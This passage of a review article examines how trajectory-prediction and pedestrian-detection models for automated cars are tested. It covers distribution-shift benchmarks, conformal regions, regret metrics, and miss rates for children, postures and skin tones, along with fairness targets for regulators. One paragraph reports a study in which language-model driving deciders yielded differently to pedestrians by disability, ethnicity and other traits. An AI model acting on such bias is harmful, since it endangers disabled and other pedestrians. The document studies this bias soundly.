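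The attacks also say nothing direct about pedestrians, because the scenes concerned vehicles waiting to enter a roundabout.

Schumann and colleagues also tested distribution shift by running models trained on Argoverse 2, which is mostly American, on the roundabouts in rounD. Wayformer's average error was 3.21 m, compared with 1.36 m when it was trained on rounD. Both the country and the road type changed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the larger error. Brief extra training on rounD cut the error to 1.27 m, slightly lower than training on rounD alone.

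The researchers also asked whether each model could predict if an entering vehicle would go first or give way. Here the American-trained models did almost as well as the others. Given one driver who went and one who waited, they assigned the first a higher probability of going about 97 to 98 per cent of the time. But their probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average error of between 42 and 50 percentage points, and the best model trained on the roundabouts still had an error of 26. A planner that multiplies probability by harm, as the Munich planner does, would miscalculate the risk from these forecasts even though the models usually rank the drivers correctly.

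Another experiment casts doubt on rankings in general. Schumann and colleagues trained each model nine times on Argoverse 2, holding back a different ninth of the data each time. Wayformer's scores varied little, but AutoBot's varied widely. On measures that grade a whole scene at once, the model FJMP did better or worse than Wayformer depending on which ninth was held back. A regulator who set a pass mark would therefore need results from several training runs. Otherwise, a developer could keep retraining until one run happened to pass.

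### Splitting one dataset into seen and unseen scenes

Testers who alter paths always have to ask whether anyone would move that way. They can avoid this question by leaving the recordings as they are and changing which ones the model learns from. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* with about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public recordings.

The method uses a characterisation function $c$ to describe each scene, for example by a number, and a splitting function $f$ to label the scene "seen" or "unseen" from that description. The model trains only on seen scenes, and the unseen ones, about 15 per cent of the total, are kept for testing. Researchers can study a new kind of rarity by supplying a new $c$ and $f$, without recording more traffic.

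Navarro and colleagues built three benchmarks in this way:

- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that, according to human annotators, had no influence on the ego-agent, the vehicle at the centre of the scene. It holds back the scenes with the most of them and then deletes these bystanders before testing. A good model's forecast should not change.
- EgoSafeShift gives each scene a score for how much danger the ego-agent has to anticipate, and holds back the highest-scoring scenes.
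- Environments converts each road map into a network, groups similar networks, and holds back the groups that stand out most clearly from the rest.

They tested four well-known models and a naive one that uses only the ego-agent's own past movement. The next table gives the average change for the five models between seen and unseen scenes, where a plus sign means that the result got worse:

| Benchmark | Final error, best of six | Miss rate | Collision rate |
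|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, for comparison | +1% | +1% | 0% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21% | +26% | −22% |
| EgoSafeShift | +11% | +2% | +26% |
| Environments | +13% | +9% | −5% |

The collision rate here is the share of scenes in which a predicted path passes within 25 cm of another road user's actual path. On BackgroundAgents, it fell by 22 per cent while the miss rate rose by 26 per cent. The collision rate probably fell because the test had removed many of the road users that a predicted path could hit, so the drop is not evidence that the predictions were safer.

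By contrast, on EgoSafeShift, the benchmark closest to the aim of preventing injury, the miss rate hardly changed from ordinary to dangerous scenes, but the collision rate rose by 26 per cent. An authority that judged robustness by miss rate alone would have concluded that dangerous scenes were almost as easy as ordinary ones.

The Environments benchmark is less demanding than it sounds. Its most distinctive roads were long, straight corridors with few crossing points, so a model trained on complicated streets faced simpler ones. Final errors still rose by 13 per cent, which Navarro and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting braking and acceleration. The result doesn't show how the models would handle an unfamiliar, complicated junction.

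None of the three benchmarks reports errors for pedestrians or cyclists separately. Navarro and colleagues list the mix of road users as a possible future benchmark, and their method would allow it. A researcher could hold back every scene in which someone crosses the road between junctions, the kind of scene Uber's specification left out.

### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues combined the results into two scores. For each measure $m$, they divided a reference model's error by the tested model's error, so a ratio above 1 means that the tested model did better. They took the geometric mean of the ratios for seen and unseen scenes, then averaged over the set $\mathcal M$ of five measures:

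$$\rho_{\text{split}}^{(m)}=\frac{m_{\text{split}}^{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{split}}^{\text{model}}},\qquad r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}^{(m)}\,\rho_{\text{unseen}}^{(m)}}$$

For the quality score, the reference is the naive model. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on a random split. On BackgroundAgents, Wayformer had the highest quality, 3.10, and MTR had the highest stability, 0.991. Averaged over all three benchmarks, the scores are:

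| Model | Quality | Stability | Collision rate, unseen EgoSafeShift scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 5.3% |

AutoBot has the worst stability score but by far the lowest collision rate in the dangerous scenes. Its collision rate rose by 45 per cent between seen and unseen scenes, more than any other model's, but it started so low that it was still less than half of MTR's. Navarro and colleagues warn that relative degradation can mislead. Anyone choosing a predictor to protect people would care about the collision rate in unseen scenes, and the stability score is a poor guide to that rate.

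A different weakness of the quality score is that accuracy in metres can make up for predicted collisions. The score gives equal weight to five measures, four of which concern distance from the true path, so collisions supply only a fifth of the result. Wayformer's score of 3.10 on BackgroundAgents combines a ratio of 4.5 for final error with 0.66 for collisions. Wayformer had the highest quality score, yet its predictions collided with other road users more often than those of a model that could not perceive them.

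MTR's stability of 0.991 depends partly on the deleted bystanders. In the unseen scenes, its final error was 21 per cent worse and its miss rate 26 per cent worse, but its collision rate fell by 39 per cent, which raised the average. Without the collision rate, its stability would be 0.93. MTR would still rank first, but the shift would no longer appear almost harmless.

The naive model ranks first for overall stability because of Environments, where its errors were smaller than on the random split, even in the seen scenes. A stability score above 1 may therefore mean only that the scenes were easier. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model once per benchmark and attributed all the differences to the shift. The STEP results make that assumption doubtful, particularly for AutoBot, whose results varied widely between training runs.

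### Counting the large errors

Averages also hide the large errors that matter most to a pedestrian at a kerb. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) counted these errors in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*. They used drone recordings of one intersection in Aachen, Germany, and predicted the next 2.4 seconds of each pedestrian's path from the previous 1.6 seconds.

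The researchers changed the training so that large errors cost more. If a forecast was off by more than 1 m along either map axis, the squared error counted 1.2 times. In a second step, they told the model whether the pedestrian was in one of four crossing areas and how soon nearby vehicles would hit the pedestrian if nobody changed course. The results for 59,095 test samples were:

| Model | Mean final error | Final errors over 1 m | Share of samples |
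|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.550 m | 7,521 | 12.7% |
| Large errors cost more | 0.503 m | 6,033 | 10.2% |
| With crossing areas and vehicles added | 0.491 m | 5,655 | 9.6% |

The first change lowered the mean error by 9 per cent and the number of large errors by 20 per cent, so the mean alone understated the improvement. The extra information helped only because the model first condensed it in a separate step. When the researchers fed it straight into the standard network, the mean final error rose to 3.7 m.

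Each sample starts 0.2 seconds after the previous one, so one pedestrian can contribute dozens of overlapping samples. The test set contained at most about a fifth of the site's 2,099 recorded pedestrians, or roughly 420 people. The drop of 1,488 large errors could therefore come from much better forecasts for a small number of people. Counting the pedestrians with at least one large error would show how many benefited.

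The penalty also takes no account of direction, so it applies to a 1.1 m error along the pavement as well as one into the road. An error of 0.9 m along both axes adds up to 1.27 m but incurs no penalty, because neither part exceeds 1 m. Avineri and colleagues chose the 1 m limit themselves and described it as a practical tolerance without a proven link to danger. They also warned against reading the results as evidence of lower crash risk, because they did not test what a car would have done with the forecasts.

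### Recognising an unfamiliar scene while driving

The tests described so far take place before a car goes into service. A car on the road can't measure its own forecast errors in time, because a pedestrian's actual path is known only after the car has had to act. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) addresses this with software that predicts the second half of an already observed path from the first half, then compares the prediction with what happened.

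The size of the error turned out to be almost useless for spotting unfamiliar scenes. De Vita and colleagues instead calculated how strongly the error would push the network to change its internal representation of the scene. In mathematical terms, the score is the length of a gradient:

$$S=\big\lVert\nabla_{h}\,\mathcal L_{\text{past}}\big\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$ is the error in predicting the second half of the observed path, and $h$ is the input to the network's last layer. The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds and does not change the car's main predictor.

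On recordings that included new cities and bad weather, the score ranked an unfamiliar scene above a familiar one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method and 50 per cent for guessing. The score is still a weak alarm. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of familiar scenes would catch only about 19 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

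The results on a second dataset, Argoverse, were less reliable. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data, then tested whether the score could be used to tell these unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. It separated them 70 to 79 per cent of the time, but the unfamiliar scenes often had lower scores, the opposite of the usual pattern. The researchers suspected that removing so much data had harmed training. A score used for an alarm on the road would need to move in a predictable direction when a scene is unfamiliar.

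The method did much better at warning of collisions in a simple driving simulator. One second before impact, it ranked a run that ended in a collision above a safe one 96 per cent of the time at intersections and roundabouts, and almost always when vehicles merged. A one-second warning would let a car travelling at 50 km/h slow to about 27 km/h before impact, if it reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s².

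However, half of the 2,000 test runs ended in a collision. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 on a real road is about to end in a collision. With the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the same assumption about normal distributions, the system would catch about 80 per cent of those scenes but raise more than 600 false alarms for each one it caught. If the car braked hard at every alarm, it would endanger the people behind it, as Zoox's needless braking did.

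### Would the planner have acted differently?

Hagenus and colleagues point out that a large displacement error in a perturbation test may have no effect on what the car does, so a high average error doesn't by itself imply a collision.

Planning-aware metrics address this by running the planner twice, once with the forecast $\hat Y$ and once with the true future $Y$. If $u(\cdot)$ is the action the planner chooses and $C$ is the cost of that action in the true future, the damage done by the forecast is

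$$\text{regret}=C\big(u(\hat Y),Y\big)-C\big(u(Y),Y\big)$$

The person at the kerb may wait or step out and end up 4.2 m into the road. In this example, the penalty is 1 for each second of delay, 3 for braking and 1,000 for a collision. If the model predicts that the person will wait and they step out, the regret is $1000-3=997$. If it predicts that they will step out and they wait, the regret is 3. The displacement error is 4.2 m in both cases.

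The measure can also show whether a test favours overcautious forecasts. Suppose a car meets ten people separately and one of them steps out. A model that always predicts a step has a total regret of 27, and one that never does has a regret of 997. If only one person in 10,000 steps out, the totals are 29,997 and 997, so the model that never gives a warning scores better. The penalty for a collision would have to exceed 30,000, or about eight hours of delay, to reverse that result. Any defensible penalty for a serious injury is probably far higher, but somebody has to choose it, which is the same ethical choice left unresolved in the Munich planner.

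Planning-aware metrics depend on other assumptions too. Regret is calculated for one planner, so updating the planner can change which predictor looks best. A planner that slows down at every kerb gives low regret even with a poor predictor. And the people in a recording can't react when the planner does something the recorded car did not, so the calculated regret may be wrong in the cases where the forecast changes the car's behaviour.

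### The price of robustness on ordinary scenes

Training a model on disturbed data tends to make it less accurate on ordinary data, and a car spends nearly all its time in ordinary scenes. Suppose such training halves a predictor's rate of dangerous failures in disturbed scenes, from 20 to 10 per cent, but raises it in ordinary scenes from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The overall failure rate falls by about a quarter if one scene in 100 is disturbed, but rises by about 8 per cent if only one in 1,000 is. The break-even point is roughly one disturbed scene in 500.

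A perturbation test can't show which side of that point a fleet is on, because it searches for the worst disturbance without measuring how often it occurs. Developers would have to estimate that frequency from their own driving records. Hagenus and colleagues recommend retesting every retrained model on ordinary scenes, and report that mixing ordinary and disturbed scenes during training can reduce the loss.

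The trade-off can be avoided, as in the Aachen study, where the heavier penalty reduced both the mean error and the number of large errors. The European rule for groups of road users would still require a check on whether accuracy fell for any group, since a model could become better for drivers and slightly worse for cyclists without its average error changing.

### Regions with a guaranteed probability

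Conformal prediction draws a region around the forecast and guarantees how often the person will end up inside it, so the target is that frequency rather than a score for a single predicted path. Set-based prediction also produces regions, but it bases them on assumed limits to how people move, while conformal prediction bases them on the model's past errors.

The tester runs the finished model on $n$ recorded cases that it did not train on and sorts the final errors from smallest to largest. To allow a failure rate of $\alpha$, the tester takes the error in position $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the radius $q$. For a new case,

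$$P\big(\lVert y_{\text{new}}-\hat y_{\text{new}}\rVert\le q\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

With 999 recorded cases and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent, $k$ is 990. If the 990th error is 1.8 m, a circle with a radius of 1.8 m will contain the new person at least 99 per cent of the time. This holds if the new case is no different in kind from the old ones, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 990 of those places lie within the radius.

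This works for any predictor, though a very bad one gets a larger circle. An authority could therefore fix the probability and compare developers by the size of their circles, so an overly cautious forecast that covered the whole street would score poorly.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift because it requires new cases to come from the same kind of traffic as the recorded ones. A radius measured in dry weather in Phoenix carries no guarantee in snow in Pittsburgh. Adaptive versions widen the region after each miss and can restore the guaranteed average over a long run, but they can't prevent the misses that trigger the widening.

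The guarantee is also an average over everyone. If one person in 200 at a kerb steps out, a 99 per cent region could miss everyone who steps out and still meet the guarantee by covering those who wait. Even 99 per cent is a low standard for a busy street. If a car passes ten pedestrians per mile, about one every ten miles would be outside the region, though most of them would be in no danger.

A stricter version measures a separate radius for each type of person or place, so that good forecasts for adults on wide pavements can't offset bad ones for children beside parked cars. The car must be able to recognise each type before it makes the forecast, so "people who are about to step out" can't be one of them. Each type also needs at least 99 recorded cases of its own for a 99 per cent region and at least 9,999 for a 99.99 per cent region. With fewer, the only region the method can guarantee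 has no outer limit.

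## Unequal errors for children, older people and disabled people

The ethical aim is for a child, an 80-year-old or a wheelchair user to be as safe in front of an automated car as anyone else. The European expert group based its rule for groups on injuries, which take years to count when a group is small. Researchers have instead measured how often detectors miss members of each group and, more rarely, the size of the forecast errors for them. A developer can set a separate error limit for children only if someone has labelled which pedestrians in the recordings are children. Few driving datasets contain such labels, and even fewer label disabilities.

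### People whom detectors miss

A person the detector misses has no predicted path, so a detector that misses some groups more often makes the forecasts unequal too. A detector's miss rate is the share of people it fails to detect.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detection methods on a standard collection of urban photographs. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. Across all 33 methods, the gap between children and adults was about 4 percentage points and statistically significant, while the gap between women and men was not significant. But the test covered only 589 people, about 41 of them children, and Brandão assigned all the labels himself. The significance test treated the methods as the sample, so it shows that the pattern is consistent across methods. It is weak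 evidence about other children, because every method was tested on the same small group.

In a larger test, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two annotators labelled 20,115 pedestrians, 591 of whom were children, as adults or children. The final version, *Bias behind the Wheel*, reports that the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. The gap was significant for all eight detectors.

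The gap was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night. The overall gap is smaller than both because only 12 per cent of the labelled children appear in night images, compared with 26 per cent of the adults, and detectors are more likely to miss people of any age at night. If the children had appeared at night as often as the adults, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

Li and colleagues attributed the gap partly to image size, because children take up fewer pixels and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. They did not compare children with adults of the same image size, so size may explain only part of the gap. Brandão suggested that detectors also miss children because children appear less often in training images and because they run, play and bend down more than adults do. Li and colleagues found that the gap remained when they removed up to 80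 per cent of the adults from the test set, so the number of adults in the test does not explain it. The training data could still contribute, because this check left them unchanged.

The results for gender and skin tone are less clear. Detectors missed women 1.19 points more often than men overall, which was not significant, but the gap rose to a significant 3.37 points at night. The first version of the study reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 points more often than light-skinned people, and its title was based on that result. In the final version, detectors missed light-skinned people 0.44 points more often, which was not significant overall, although three of the detectors missed them significantly more often. Only one dataset had skin tone labels, with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so a claim about detectors in general would need more data.

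### Newer detectors and posture

These tests used older, publicly available detectors on single images. A car gets several chances to detect someone as it approaches, and many cars also use lidar, so Brandão expected the inequality in real crashes to differ from the inequality he measured.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, and grouped the pedestrians by posture instead of age. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in a walking stance. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back, which is worrying because someone crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points,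 compared with 4.7 for the head. A parked car hides the lower body of an adult and may hide nearly all of a small child.

The posture gaps remained when the researchers left out the smaller figures, so image size does not explain those gaps. It is still unclear whether image size explains the gap for children, because the dataset labels the researchers used did not include age.

Young pedestrians are still treated as a difficult case in work from 2026. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) presents a thermal-camera detector for them and notes that traditional datasets lack age-specific labels. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which concerns workplaces rather than roads, cites recent studies that found children harder to detect than adults. Neither remark shows how large the gap between children and adults is in a current driving system.

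### Forecast errors by age

Many prediction models apply one average pattern of behaviour to everybody, according to the review *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023). An average drawn mostly from adults may poorly predict how a child or a slow walker moves.

The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety* (Xu and Wang, 2025), a report for R-SEAT, a transport research centre in Florida. Xu and Wang tested three versions of two published models on recordings from car-mounted cameras. The recordings came mainly from Kremenchuk in Ukraine (the JAAD dataset), Toronto (PIE) and Tokyo (TITAN). The models used half a second of observation of each pedestrian to predict the next 1.5 seconds.

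Xu and Wang counted people up to 14 as children and people from 65 as older. They measured the squared error, in pixels, of the box around the person. Squaring exaggerates differences, so the last column below converts their percentages into distances:

| Model and dataset | Group | Squared error above that for adults | As a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiTraP-D, JAAD | Children | 23% | 11% |
| BiTraP-D, PIE | Children | 217% | 78% |
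| BiTraP-D, TITAN | Children | 25% | 12% |
| SGNet, PIE | Children | 254% | 88% |
| SGNet, PIE | Older people | 42% | 19% |

The large error figures for children in Toronto come from very few people. Children make up 0.9 per cent of PIE's 1,835 pedestrians, or about 17, and the test used only some of them. A few very bad forecasts could produce the whole difference, and differences between children and adults on PIE and TITAN were often not statistically significant. Pixel errors also depend on distance from the camera, since a half-metre mistake covers more pixels when the person is close.

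The differences between older people and other adults were statistically significant on PIE and TITAN, but Xu and Wang's test understates the uncertainty because their samples are overlapping two-second tracks. On JAAD, all three models predicted older people better than other adults. Xu and Wang retrained the models to check this, got the same result and attributed it to statistical noise. Another possibility is that some older people are easier to predict because they walk slowly and steadily.

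The third version, BiTraP-NP, predicted 20 paths per person, and Xu and Wang scored only the most accurate one. On JAAD its error was highest for adults, but best-of-20 scoring makes this a poor guide to how the groups would fare on the road.

The age differences became more significant as the forecasts got longer. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 2.3 seconds to stop, so its planner needs forecasts longer than the 1.5 seconds that Xu and Wang tested.

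Their summary also names disability among the characteristics they studied, but their results cover only age and gender. This matters because, according to research they cite, pedestrians who use wheelchairs are 36 per cent more likely than others to be killed by a vehicle. The evidence on age may predate the report, since the abstract of *Discovering and Understanding Algorithmic Biases in Autonomous Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions* (2022) describes the same problem in very similar words.

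Disability does appear in a test of the part of the system that decides how the car acts. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examined language models and vision-language models, which some researchers propose using to make a car's decisions. The models' decisions about giving way differed significantly with the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and socio-economic status, and disability was the most consistent source of bias across models. The benchmark does not measure forecast error, but it shows that equal forecasts would not guarantee equal treatment, because the part of the system that acts on them may be biased.

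### Why so few datasets label age and disability

The evidence on forecasts by age therefore comes from one small set of experiments, and there is almost none on forecasts by disability. Part of the reason is that age and disability are hard to label. A person in the distance may be a short adult or a tall child, and Xu and Wang suspect that annotators label doubtful cases as adults. Li and colleagues left out disability because they did not think annotators could identify it consistently from a car's camera. Deafness and poor sight affect how someone crosses a road but, unlike a wheelchair, they usually aren't visible.

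Labelling also raises privacy questions. Brandão noted that it is difficult to collect street images in which age and gender are recognisable, and that some countries may restrict photographs of children. A label that says a particular person used a wheelchair at a particular crossing reveals information about their health and whereabouts. Gannamaneni (2023) explored using an AI model to generate missing labels in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets*. This reduces human effort but does not protect privacy, and if the labelling model also mistakes children for adults, the test will miss children it is meant to count.

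A developer could solve much of the problem by paying wheelchair users, blind people and families with children to cross a closed test road, if they consent to being recorded and labelled in the data. People may move differently on a test road, and the sample would be small, but even 300 recorded crossings by wheelchair users would be enough to reveal a large difference in error.

DREDF, a US disability rights organisation, objects in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs* to developers who treat disabled people as "edge cases" that merit less consideration in design. NHTSA rejected the same label for emergency scenes. A group's rarity in a dataset reflects where and when someone filmed, and doesn't make the group's safety less important.

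### Four targets and four different winners

Even with good labels, someone has to decide what equal protection requires. Let $m_g$ be the share of people in group $g$ whom the system misses, $w_g$ the group's share of all pedestrians, and $s_g$ the weight given to a miss in that group, based on how badly a collision would injure the person. Four targets are possible:

- Equal error: $m_g$ is the same for every group.
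- A maximum error: $m_g\le c$ for every group, where $c$ is a fixed limit.
- The best result for the worst-off group: the developer minimises $\max_g m_g$.
- Error weighted by severity: the developer minimises $\sum_g w_g s_g m_g$.

Suppose that adults are 95 per cent of pedestrians and children 5 per cent. Model A misses 10 per cent of adults and 30 per cent of children, so its overall miss rate is $0.95\times10+0.05\times30=11$ per cent. Model B misses 8 per cent of adults and 40 per cent of children, for an overall rate of 9.6 per cent. B would rank higher on a leaderboard based on the overall rate, but among 10,000 pedestrians it misses 190 fewer adults and 50 more children than A.

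Two more invented models complete the comparison. The last column counts each missed child five times:

| Model | Adults missed | Children missed | Overall | Gap | Weighted misses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 11.0% | 20 points | 17.0 |
| B | 8% | 40% | 9.6% | 32 points | 17.6 |
| C | 32% | 32% | 32.0% | 0 points | 38.4 |
| D | 14% | 24% | 14.5% | 10 points | 19.3 |

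B has the lowest overall rate, C has equal error across groups, D is best for the worst-off group, and A has the fewest weighted misses. A maximum of 35 per cent for any group would exclude only B, while a maximum of 25 per cent would leave only D. Choosing any of these criteria is an ethical decision, and so is reporting only the overall rate.

The main objection to equal error is that it allows levelling down. C, for example, has no gap, but it misses more children and more adults than A. This problem also arises with real detectors. Of those that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest age gap, but it missed 50.4 per cent of children and 37.7 per cent of adults. Faster R-CNN had a gap of 20.8 points, but it missed only 26.1 per cent of children and 5.2 per cent of adults. An authority that chose CSP over Faster R-CNN for its smaller gap would nearly double the number of children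 missed.

A maximum error for every group avoids this, because making adults less safe never helps a model to pass. However, the maximum, $c$, can be set too high. A limit of 35 per cent would approve model A although it misses children three times as often as adults, and a developer whose model has passed has no further reason to improve it. People who favour equal error rates can fairly say that everyone can see a gap, while a lenient limit can make poor protection look acceptable. That is a good reason to publish the gap alongside the limit, but not to make closing the gap the target.

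Putting the worst-off group first has a different drawback. Among 10,000 pedestrians, model D misses 30 fewer children than model A but 380 more adults. Someone who believes that children deserve special care may still reject that exchange, particularly because the additional adults missed include frail people. The rule is easier to defend when the gain for one group and the loss for the other are closer in size, or when driving more slowly can offset the added risk to adults.

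Severity weights make the trade-off between missed children and missed adults explicit, but they may not favour children. A has fewer weighted misses than B only if a missed child counts more than 3.8 times as much as a missed adult. If children are hurt no worse than adults at a given speed, weights based on injury alone would give B fewer weighted misses. A weight of five for children would need a further reason, such as their limited ability to judge traffic. Older people have a strong claim to a higher weight because they are more easily injured.

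Xu and Wang treated errors as equal if accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. As a regulatory target, this would favour developers with less data on children, since a difference is less likely to be significant in a smaller sample. A developer with data on only 17 children could pass because the sample was too small to reveal a difference. An authority should instead require developers to show that the error for each group is below the limit. For a limit of 10 per cent, that would take about 30 independent cases without a miss.

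For forecasts, the choice of error measure matters as much as the choice of target. If a model misjudges everyone's speed by 10 per cent, its error after three seconds is 0.24 m for an older person walking at 0.8 m/s and 0.9 m for a child running at 3 m/s. To achieve equal error in metres, the model would need nearly four times the relative accuracy for the child. It is fairer to count the times a model fails to predict soon enough that someone will step into the road, because this measures the same practical failure for both.

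The most defensible rule for a regulator is probably to set a strict maximum error for every group and ban updates that make any group worse off. The developer can then choose the model with the lowest overall error among those that pass. This would rule out B as a replacement for A, and it would never reward C. It would also rule out D, so a developer who wanted to miss fewer children would have to do so without missing more adults.

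### Remedies and their costs

Adding suitable training data is the most obvious way to do that. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave a small version of YOLOv12 extra training on pedestrian images. With a strict setting that accepted only detections with at least 75 per cent confidence, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Extra misses, legs together against walking stance | 12.6 points | 6.8 points |
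| Extra misses, straight elbows against bent | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Extra misses, side view against back view | 7.7 points | 11.5 points |

The training improved the detector's average performance and roughly halved the gaps for leg and elbow positions, but the gap for people seen from the side grew by half. Checking only leg and elbow positions would have made the detector seem fairer without revealing the wider gap.

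Lowering the confidence threshold helps much more. The larger YOLOv12 missed 51.3 per cent of people at the strict setting and 5.5 per cent with no threshold, and its gap for people with their legs together fell from 15.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms and needless braking. Neither Khoshkdahan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured false alarms by group, because a false alarm involves no real pedestrian whose group could be recorded.

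Reweighting makes some errors count more than others in training, as Avineri and colleagues did in the Aachen study without any loss of average accuracy. Their method needs no age labels, which avoids the privacy problem. It should help children if their errors are among the largest, but the researchers did not report results by age. Weighting errors by group is more direct but riskier, because with only 17 children in a dataset, a high weight may lead the model to memorise how those 17 moved instead of learning how children generally move.

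Li and colleagues proposed brightening images and raising their contrast before detection. Their results give little support for raising contrast to help children, because the age gap was about 18 points at both the lowest and the highest contrast. The results are more encouraging for brightening, since the gap was smaller in daylight, but brightening a dark image cannot restore detail that the camera never captured.

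Simulation could supply thousands of examples of children and wheelchair users without filming anyone. Xu and Wang planned to use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, along with artificial training examples and a training penalty for differences between groups. They reported no results for these remedies, so any drawbacks are unknown. Simulated people also move only as the programmer expects. If the programmer has never watched a wheelchair user approach a dropped kerb, the simulator will produce many more examples with the same gap as the original data.
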